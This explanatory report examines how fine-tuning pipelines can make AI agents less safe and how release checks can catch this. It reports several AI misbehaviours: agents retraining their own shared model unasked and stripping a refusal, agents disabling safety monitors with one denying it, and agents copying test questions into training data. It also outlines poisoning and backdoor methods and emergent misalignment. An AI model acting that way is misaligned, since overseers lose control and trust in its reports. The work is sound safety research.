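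An agent can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% once its prompt included strategies saved from earlier work. They also gave a simulated customer-service agent a memory of past conversations. It suddenly became less safe around the 60th round, after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. When agents built tools and reused them in security-sensitive tasks, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. None of these agents retrained its model, but a pipeline that trains on highly rated conversations could build a habit like granting unreasonable refunds into the weights.

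### Bad examples in one narrow area

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

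Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention behind the answers as well as from their content. Training on secure code did not make models misaligned, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The misaligned models still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so a release check that measures only refusals could miss the problem. Misaligned answers were more common when the questions resembled the training data, for example when the model had to answer in the form of code.

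Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even a single rank-1 adapter, which has very few parameters, is enough to cause the effect.

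One explanation is that models already contain a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a harmful character, and bad examples strengthen it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), adding such a pattern to an otherwise unmodified model made it broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as contested.

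Filtering can work here if the filter checks for the right fault. A security scanner could find much of the insecure code, but a filter for length, format or offensive language would not. The filter may not need to catch every bad example. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. A pipeline with a weak verifier could reach that share of wrong examples on hard tasks, as in the earlier example with WebVoyager's judge. Most of these would be genuine attempts that failed, which may be less harmful than answers that seem designed to hurt the user. Successful reward hacking is more worrying because the verifier is likely to accept it repeatedly.

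### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that doesn't mention them. They gave a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

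Misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through filtered training data. Cloud and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed every wrong answer and everything that a judge model rated even slightly suspicious, which was 56% of the data. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 8% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

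The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched base models. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, did not reliably pass preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues prove that in one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher can't move away from the teacher's trait if both started from the same weights. A simple case shows why. Let d be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about Jd. If the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step points in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap of that step with the teacher's change is

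dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative, whatever the training data is about. The proof covers only one small step and doesn't say how much of a trait a full training run will transfer.

Researchers have also looked for the signal in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced it to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would choose differently. Ignoring these tokens in training mostly removed the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a steering vector (a fixed pattern added to the model's internal values) that has much the same effect as the teacher's instructions. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to adapters. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network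 that recognizes handwritten digits. But if adapters make the effect stronger, pipelines that use them would be more exposed.

Filtering training data by meaning doesn't stop subliminal learning, and a model that acts as the filter could introduce a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method in which a biased model only selects existing examples that agree with its bias. Using a teacher from another model family is a better precaution than filtering, but it loses the protection against forgetting that on-policy data provides.

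The same risk arises when a pipeline retrains an adapter from scratch on stored runs. If an earlier version had become misaligned, training on its runs could make the new adapter misaligned too, even if every run looks harmless.

### Data planted by outsiders

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means planting examples in it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on ordinary text and a small number of poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,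 and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

Part of this result carries over to fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, plus varying numbers of poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they didn't repeat the comparison of model sizes, and the figure of 250 comes from training from scratch, so fine-tuning may need more or fewer. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation, would require more.

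If the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, keeping old data has a drawback. If five planted examples get past the filters every day, a pipeline that never deletes anything will have 250 of them after 50 days, however much clean data it has also collected. Spot checks also become less useful as the clean data grows. A person who reads 200 examples at random is almost certain to see at least one planted example if there are 250 among 10,000, but has only a 39% chance if there are 250 among 100,000.

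An attacker could reach a pipeline through web pages, user feedback or shared adapters. The electrical-drawings run fetched 66 web pages, and anyone able to edit one of them could have influenced the adapter. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in a training set. They also cite an attack that poisoned the human feedback used to train a model, which is a concern for any service that learns from its users' ratings. A shared adapter is harder to check because it often comes without its training data. Methods that mix existing adapters could bring in a backdoor from one of them without any training.

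An ordinary safety test is unlikely to find a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they included a few chosen words. In a test without those words, 4.2% of its answers got the worst safety score, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the words were added, 63.3% did.

Filters catch some planted data but can miss much of it. Three standard moderation tools each flagged 17% to 27% of 100 openly harmful answers, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. But none of the four flagged any of the ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote to weaken refusals without mentioning anything harmful. After training on those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 87.3% of harmful requests.

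### How well do the defences work?

The table compares four defences by the share of unsafe or misaligned answers. The tests and models differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Before the harmful training | After it, no defence | With the defence | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% | 500 more examples |
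| Safety training after self-training (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | 36.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% | Another round of training |
| Blocking a harmful pattern during fine-tuning | Not given | 27.7% | 0.0% | Finding the pattern, then an extra operation throughout training |
| Steering the model towards honesty (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.0% | 40.7% | 20.8% to 24.2% | Finding the direction, then an extra operation while answering |

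Safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, are the easiest defence to add to a pipeline. Qi and colleagues found that they prevented almost half of the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Using more didn't help, since 1,000 examples left the harmfulness rate at 22.1%. A pipeline that adds them should also check that the model hasn't begun to refuse harmless requests.

Restricting how the model can change gave the best result in the table. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a harmful pattern from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, which eliminated misaligned answers and made the model's answers more coherent. Removing a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect, and neither did applying the restriction to the weight updates, perhaps because the model could still produce the pattern through other weights. *RefusalGuard*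 protects the directions linked to refusal and reports much better safety than ordinary LoRA after training on mathematics, with competitive mathematics scores. Both methods depend on knowing in advance which patterns to block or protect, so they may not help against a harm that nobody has studied.

Recording where data came from is useful mainly when something goes wrong. If the pipeline records each example's source and the model version that wrote it, it can remove everything that came from a poisoned website or a misaligned teacher and retrain. For a small adapter, this may take less than an hour. The records can also show when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking the origins of both data and models, but they don't measure how much harm this would prevent. If an adapter arrives without its data, developers may be able to inspect its weights instead.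 *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* used only a student's LoRA update to identify traits the student had picked up.

Testing after every round is necessary because the same recipe can give different results. Cao and colleagues' probes let part of this testing use less computation, because the model only has to read each request, not write an answer for a judge to score. Within each family of fine-tuned versions, the probe readings ranked the versions fairly well by how many refusals they had lost, with absolute rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.93. Cao and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, and their probe readings aren't comparable between different base models. A pipeline could use the probes to reject bad versions early, then run full tests on the rest.

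The full tests should include open-ended questions in the format the agent was trained on, because refusal tests can miss emergent misalignment. They should also compare each version with both the original model and the previous version. Otherwise, a gradual decline like Absolute-Zero's could pass every test.

### Can training data make a model safer?

Well-chosen data can also repair a model. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a misaligned model improved markedly after further training on a few good examples, even when these came from a different narrow subject. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Frequent retraining could be an advantage, because a pipeline that detects a problem can train a correction the same day.

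Training on data unrelated to safety may still make a model safer. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training. After training on mathematics or medical questions, it complied with 0.3% to 1.0% in all six runs, a difference of only three to five requests out of 288. Subliminal learning could in principle also pass on good traits, since the proof applies to any change in the teacher, but Cloud and colleagues tested only preferences and misalignment.

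The evidence that training can restore a model's safety is weaker than the evidence that training can reduce it. Neither Qi and colleagues' safety examples nor Shao and colleagues' extra training fully restored the models' original safety. A pipeline should therefore keep the last version that passed its safety tests and return to it while correcting a new version that fails.

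## Can an agent retrain its own model when nobody asked?

An agent can retrain its own model unasked if it has the means to train and deploy it. In experiments that the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026, a coding agent was asked to fix an application's wrong answers. Without being told to train anything, it retrained the model behind the application and put the new version into service. The agent ran on the same model, so later instances of it used the new weights too. The experiments also showed that such an update can store private information in the weights and remove a refusal that the model had learned. The setup made retraining easy, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary companies.

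### One model in two jobs

Irregular ran two instances of an open-weight model on its own servers, both loaded from the same saved copy of the weights. One powered a coding agent that did ordinary software work. The other powered an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. For example, when asked to add a column showing each rating minus 1.09, the application had to write a line of kelp that named the table and defined the new column.

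The application initially scored 0% on a set of test queries. Because kelp was made up, the model couldn't have learned it in its original training, so any later success had to come from something the agent changed.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software, the model's weights and the deployment path for releasing new versions to users. It could have changed the software around the model, but it identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and replaced it.

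In the training systems described so far, a person had asked for a better model. PostTrainBench tells its agents to train one, and MetaClaw's designers built weight updates into the assistant. Irregular's agent decided to retrain its model without being asked. Whether such an agent trains an adapter or changes all the weights matters less than usual, because either way the new version replaces the model that everything else loads.

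### What made retraining more likely?

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. Irregular described carrying out the whole update as "less reliable".

Agents may fail to complete the updates they propose, which offers some protection today, but this protection will probably shrink. To complete an update, an agent has to prepare data, get a training job to run, check the result and install it, and PostTrainBench shows agents improving quickly at the first three. Failed attempts can also do harm. If the training job crashes, the old model stays in place, but if the agent installs a bad model, every service that uses it gets worse.

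Even a low success rate could matter to a company that uses agents heavily. Suppose a maintenance agent handles 200 tickets a month and replaces the model in 1% of them. The company would average two unplanned model changes a month, with an 87% chance of at least one in any given month.

The effect of a clear fix in the code suggests that agents retrain the model because they are trying to make the application work and the model is the part that is failing. In that case, the agent changes itself only because it runs on the same model as the application. If its motive were self-modification, an easy repair elsewhere shouldn't make much difference. This is reassuring about motives, but the new weights are the same whatever the motive.

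Withholding training software would make unrequested retraining less likely but might not prevent it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights improved them by editing them directly, without training. This suggests that permission to overwrite the weights matters more than access to any particular training program. The researchers had set the model this task, so the result doesn't show that agents would try it unprompted.

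### Two side effects

Irregular showed that the updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. A company can control who opens a file, but it can't restrict access to individual facts in a model's weights in the same way. Suppose an agent collects training examples from an application's logs, and some of the logs contain customers' addresses. Only staff with access to the logs could read those addresses before the update, but afterwards anyone who can query the model, through any service that uses it, might be able to extract them. Deleting the logs wouldn't remove the information from the weights.

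Irregular points out that companies often run open models themselves to keep their data secure. This keeps the data away from an outside provider, but it doesn't stop the model from passing one department's data to another, or to the public if one of the services is public.

In the second demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had previously learned, which is consistent with the evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. When researchers fine-tune a separate copy of a model, only that copy changes, but the loss in Irregular's system affected every service and coding agent that used the model, including agents that might later be asked to do what the model used to refuse.

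Neither side effect would show up in the agent's obvious measure of success. A test of kelp queries checks only whether the translations are right, so a model can pass it while leaking addresses or complying with requests it should refuse. An agent that carefully tested its work against the request could therefore truthfully report that it had fixed the problem.

### What does an instruction to fix something authorise?

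People usually ask an agent for a result and leave the method open. This is much of what makes agents useful, since listing every permitted edit could be as much work as making the edits. But people still expect certain methods and would be surprised by others. The kelp request could have led to at least three kinds of repair.

| Repair | What else it could change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
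| Put kelp's rules in the application's prompt | Other answers from the application | Delete the text |
| Train an adapter that only the application loads | Other answers from the application | Unload the adapter |
| Retrain the shared model | Answers from every service and agent that uses it | Restore the old weights everywhere, if the agent kept them |

All three could satisfy the request. The first is the easiest to inspect, and it suits cases where the model lacks rules that are written down somewhere the agent can read.

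*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats a code edit as a change to the agent itself only when the edit goes beyond the current solution and persistently alters how the agent handles later tasks. By that standard, the first two repairs are ordinary maintenance and the third is a change to the agent. A request to fix an application seems to cover ordinary maintenance, but it is much harder to read as a request to change the agent.

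Irregular itself argues that permission for each step isn't permission for the whole sequence. Training a model and deploying one can each be a legitimate engineering task, but doing both can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. Other fields have long recognized this problem. For example, a company may let one clerk add new suppliers and another approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both, because a person with both permissions could invent a supplier and pay it.

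One could reply that the company did authorise the sequence, because it gave a maintenance agent the weights, the training tools and the deployment path without limiting their use. An employee who is given the keys to every room may fairly assume that they are allowed to enter.

This reply has some force when one person grants the access, makes the request and owns everything the model runs. In a larger company, these are likely to be different people. An administrator might provide training tools for experiments and a deployment path for software fixes without considering what an agent could do with both. The person who reports wrong kelp queries may not know that the agent has either. The teams behind the other services the model runs haven't agreed to anything, though retraining changes their products too. So the agent's access is weak evidence of what all these people would accept.

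A practical test is to imagine that the agent had asked first. If it had written "I can fix this by replacing the model that all your services use", many people would have said no or wanted to consult someone. Asking takes a minute, while a training run can take hours. However, agents that ask about everything are no use, and Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid difficult edits. The case for asking is strongest when a repair would affect people other than the one who requested it.

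### Did the experiment invite the result?

To a large extent, an agent can retrain its own model when nobody asked. Irregular chose a language the model couldn't know, which made the model an obvious possible cause of the fault, and put everything needed for retraining within the agent's reach. Its comparisons show that changing these conditions changes how often agents choose to retrain. Measuring how often this happens in real maintenance work would require records from real companies, where many faults have nothing to do with the model.

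But companies that build an automated fine-tuning pipeline create these conditions on purpose, so they have more to worry about than companies without one. The pipeline needs the weights, the training software and a way to deploy the result, and operators increasingly want an agent to run it. If the same agent also fixes bugs, or if a maintenance agent can reach the pipeline's tools, the setup is close to Irregular's.

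A human engineer might also have retrained the model, since fine-tuning is a standard response to a model that performs badly at a task. The agent compares less well with an engineer in how it treated the other services. An engineer who fixed one team's report by replacing a database that ten teams relied on would have to explain the change to the other nine, and most engineers know this before they start. The engineer would also remember the change, whereas a new instance of the agent wouldn't know the weights had been altered unless the earlier instance left a record.

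So the comparison with an engineer supports treating this as a familiar problem of controlling changes to shared systems. It gives little reason to think the agent was malicious or to exempt it from the rules engineers follow.

The objection that few systems use the same model for an agent and its application is harder to assess, because nobody seems to have counted them. Irregular says the arrangement is particularly relevant where a company hosts a capable model itself and reuses it in several roles. Many companies instead rent a closed model, whose weights their agents can't access. An agent with the right credentials might still order a fine-tuned version from the provider and connect the application to it, much as Qi and colleagues did by hand with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This would change one application without affecting the provider's other customers.

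When the coding agent and the application share a model, the damage from retraining spreads further. If they used separate models, the agent could still decide to retrain and replace the application's model, with the same risk of leaked data and lost refusals in that one product.

When a server runs many adapters on one shared base model, an agent can add an adapter without affecting the others. If it retrained the base model instead, it would change how every adapter behaves, and all of them would need testing again. Write access to the base model therefore deserves much tighter limits than permission to add an adapter.

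### Similar behaviour at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases from its own work in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on 3 October while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app and apparently took that to include the alerts. Three days later an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring turned off.

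These agents changed monitoring rather than weights, so they aren't further examples of retraining. But as in Irregular's experiment, an agent with a routine job altered something that protected other people, and no one had asked it to. These cases also happened during real work, which partly answers the complaint that Irregular's setup was artificial. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe incidents.

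The false denial makes the Astra case more troubling than anything in the kelp experiment. An agent might retrain a model or drop a monitor because it wants to finish the job, but that doesn't readily explain why it would give a wrong answer when asked directly what it had done. The agent may have lost track of what it had copied, or it may have concealed it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

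Some evidence suggests that training can make agents overstep less. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then worked on making it less likely to take actions users hadn't approved to finish a job. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and Rank and colleagues explain an agent's misuse of an API key on PostTrainBench the same way. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, and models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. The October cases came after that work, so it evidently didn't eliminate the problem. A maintenance agent that has learned to stay within its instructions could also stop doing so the first time it retrains itself.

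## What should be checked before an update goes live, and who decides?

A new version should pass hidden tests of its main task, tests of older skills and safety tests, then a trial on a small share of real traffic. Tests with a few hundred tasks catch large faults but can't reliably detect a one-point drop in score. These drops add up if the pipeline compares each version only with the last, so it should also compare each one with a fixed earlier version. Even thorough testing misses faults that nobody measures, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. People can't closely review every update from a fast pipeline, but they can set its limits, decide unusual cases and audit samples.

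### The release check, step by step

The order below puts the steps that expose no users first.

1. **Hidden task tests.** The pipeline runs the new version and the version in service on the same tasks, none of which appear in the training data. For an agent, these should include complete jobs.
2. **Old skills.** It retests the jobs that earlier versions handled well and scores each kind of job separately.
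3. **Safety tests.** These cover refusals, open-ended questions and jobs in which the agent should stop and ask.
4. **Trial.** A small share of users get the new version, and the pipeline compares their results with everyone else's.
5. **Full release.** All new work goes to the new version, but the old one stays ready for a rollback.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar process, so far only in theory. Under this process, nobody may change a version once its final tests begin, and a changed version needs new test tasks. A high task score can't make up for breaking a mandatory rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent may use.

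The second step can prevent severe damage. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, Fastino Labs, in which an AI agent diagnoses a deployed model's failures and retrains the model, often with LoRA. The system accepts the new model only if it fails at most two of the held-out examples that the old one got right. In seven tests with simulated logs, the system improved or preserved performance every time, while simple retraining reduced it by up to 43 points.

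### Who must not see the hidden tests?

The tests must stay hidden from everything that shapes the next version, including the agent that plans the training, the teacher model that writes examples and any engineer debugging the model. Agents on PostTrainBench copied test questions into their training data when they could read the tests. An agent that writes its own tests can also be misled by the results, even if it copies nothing.

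In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues had seven models write programs that play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. In Pong, six of the seven ended with programs that lost every point, yet the models' own tests scored these programs at 83% to 100%. The researchers then added a hidden check that told the agent only whether it had accepted or rejected a new program. In Breakout, this raised the final score of all six models tested. Showing agents the hidden check's scores made the results worse for five of the six. Each figure averages only three runs, and the runs varied widely.

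Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, built this separation into a pipeline that trains LoRA adapters to predict what short programs print. An examiner program keeps the exam questions. The training software sends it each adapter with a list of the adapter's training programs, and the examiner removes any matching questions, runs the exam and returns only totals. The training software also had its own check, which accepted any adapter with a net gain on a development set and never rejected one.

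### Why reusing a test wears it out

A hidden test becomes less reliable with reuse, even if the pipeline never reports its scores, because some versions pass partly by luck and later versions build on them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrote their own instructions and kept any change that scored higher on a reused test. The final score overstated real accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

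Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, limit the damage by returning only the accept-or-reject decision and demanding stronger evidence as the run goes on. They divide a 5% risk of ever accepting a useless update among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With one new version per round, the share available in round t, after p acceptances, is

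δ = 0.05 / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. A pipeline that updates every five hours reaches round 35 after a week. If it has accepted 10 updates by then, C is about 131 million, and the next version would have to beat the current one on about 50 tasks without losing on any. Such a pipeline would do better to bring in new hidden tasks every week or so, perhaps from recent user requests that it keeps out of training.

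Sun and colleagues tested their method on software that designs small classification models. With 2,000 test examples, taking the best-scoring change let through 75 useless or harmful updates in 30 runs, about 19% of those accepted. Their method accepted none, and its final improvement was nearly the same, at 7.02 points compared with 7.04. Hu and Tang found that, over whole runs, the stricter acceptance rules they tried did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. These results therefore support a strict check more because it keeps bad versions away from users than because it improves the final model.

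### How many tasks does a test need?

Suppose an agent passes 80% of 500 test tasks. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 3.5 percentage points

so a one-point loss is invisible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 79%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a pipeline that tests each version on its own random sample needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.01²

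or about 20,000 tasks per version.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends running both versions on the same tasks, which greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. Only tasks that one version passes and the other fails then affect the comparison. If these make up a share d of the tasks, the pipeline needs about 6.18 × d / 0.01² tasks. In Schröder's experiments, adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds disagreed on 4% to 6% of 2,340 exam questions, so 5% is a plausible value for d. The pipeline would then need about 3,100 tasks instead of 20,000. Agents that take many steps will probably disagree more often, which raises the number.

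The same noise creates a problem for Atreja and colleagues' rule. On 500 tasks with this much random disagreement, a new adapter that is as good as the old one would fail 10 to 15 tasks that the old one passed, and pass about as many that the old one failed. A limit of two such failures would reject the new adapter, so the limit has to be set according to the number of tasks in the test.

Repeating each task also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question made it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error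 is 50% too small, a reported margin of 3.5 points should be 7.

Many self-improving systems skip these calculations and keep any version that scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small models that revised their own instructions, reusing the same 40 questions. Even with one large, real improvement available, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no benefit on a separate test. The alternative in *PACE* works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the two versions disagree and the new one wins, and halves it each time the new one loses. It accepts the change once the stake reaches 20, which can happen after eight straight wins. This limits the risk of accepting a useless version to 5% per attempt, and the test can stop early when the evidence is clear. But a pipeline that tried 34 useless versions a week could still accept one or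 two of them.

### Small losses that add up

Twenty updates that each lower an agent's success rate by one percentage point take it from 80% to 60%. If the pipeline tests each version on a separate sample of 500 tasks and compares it only with the previous version, it has about an 11% chance of flagging any given one-point loss. If it also compares each version with the original, it has an 80% chance of detecting the decline once the total loss reaches about 6.5 points, so it will probably detect it by the seventh update.

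Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, turn this into a rule. The average score must rise by at least a set margin, and no category of task may fall more than a tolerance η below a reference score. If the reference is always the previous version, a category's score can fall by as much as kη over k updates. If it is the starting version, the total fall can't exceed η plus twice the measurement error, however many updates follow. A stricter rule uses the best score each category has reached so far as the reference.

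They tested the rules on a small model whose instructions were repeatedly rewritten by another copy of the model. Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs deployed a version that scored more than 20 points below its starting level in some category. None of the 30 runs did so when each category was checked against either fixed reference. In one of the 13 runs, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the score for simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 had recovered by the final version, so a test at the end would have missed every loss. Keeping any version that scored higher produced an average improvement of 44 points. Checking each category reduced that improvement by 6 points with the starting reference and by 10 with the best-so-far reference.

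None of the 15 runs that compared updates with the previous version lost a category, but these runs were too short to show losses building up. In longer simulations where improving one category often harmed another, 20% to 58% of the runs that used the previous version as the reference lost a category, compared with under 1% of those that used a fixed reference. Medical researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it regularly occurred under approval policies that didn't control their error rates.

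A reference eventually becomes outdated, for example when a shop changes its refund policy. Lonkar suggests testing the new reference directly against the old one before switching. Small losses can still add up over several switches. If each new reference may be 2 points worse than the one before, five switches allow a loss of 10 points.

### What does a release check add? The evidence from GRASP

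*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's improvement comes from testing changes before accepting them. The agent has to find the right data in electronic health records and enter orders correctly. The system edits the agent's written instructions without changing its weights, so the result is indirect evidence about adapters.

After each batch of 48 jobs, a language model reviews the failures and proposes up to four edits. The system tries each edit on 36 earlier jobs, about half of which the agent had failed. It first reruns those jobs with the current instructions, because results can change by chance. The system accepts an edit only if, compared with that rerun, it fixes more jobs than it breaks and doesn't increase the number of failures among the jobs that used to pass.

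| Version of the system (gpt-oss-120b) | Success on held-out test (%) |
|---|---|
| No added instructions | 40.6 |
| One proposal per batch, always accepted | 40.1 |
| Four proposals per batch, all accepted | 63.5 |
| Same tests run, but an edit picked at random | 67.2 |
| Check without the limit on new failures | 81.8 |
| Complete check | 88.8 |

The random version used as much computation as the complete one, so the gain came from acting on the test results. The check helped less in other settings. When Moll and colleagues added it to five other self-improvement methods, all five improved by 1.6 to 15 points on familiar kinds of task, but none improved on new kinds. In an open-ended computer environment, the complete system gained less than a point.

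A test of 36 jobs can work here, although the calculations above suggest it is far too small. One missing instruction, such as a date filter, may cause the same failure in many jobs, so fixing it has a large effect that a small test can detect. A mature agent whose updates each change its score by a point would need a much larger test. Even the 36-job test took 411 runs per batch, more than eight for every job the agent learned from.

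### Trial releases and rollback

Offline tests can't reproduce everything users do, so some companies begin with what *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives live requests but users never see its answers. This can only partly test an agent, because a shadow agent can't send an email or place an order and see the result.

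A trial with real users avoids this problem. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving the new version 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is long enough depends on how many jobs the service handles and how small a loss the company wants to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds 80% of the time and the company can tell whether each job succeeded. With 100,000 jobs a day, a 5% trial would probably detect a five-point loss in under three hours and a one-point loss in a little over two days. With 100 jobs a day, detecting even the five-point loss would take more than three months.

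The old and new versions should run at the same time, with users assigned to them at random. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that user requests may be changing during the trial, often for the same reason that the pipeline retrained the model. If the company compares the new version's results from this week with the old version's results from last week, it can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the change in requests.

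Updates should be tested before release even if they can be rolled back. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested deliberately damaged new versions of a robot's skills. A check before release rejected them all. When they were released unchecked, the robot's reward fell by an average of 14.5% until further training repaired the damage. Rollback also can't recall an email or cancel a payment that has already gone through. The operator must also remove any of the bad version's trajectories from the training data and any of its notes from the agent's memory.

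### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented failure of a release check involved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. People were involved at every stage, and the update was not an adapter from an automated pipeline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

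Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. The offline tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off", but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because the results of the offline tests and user trial were good.

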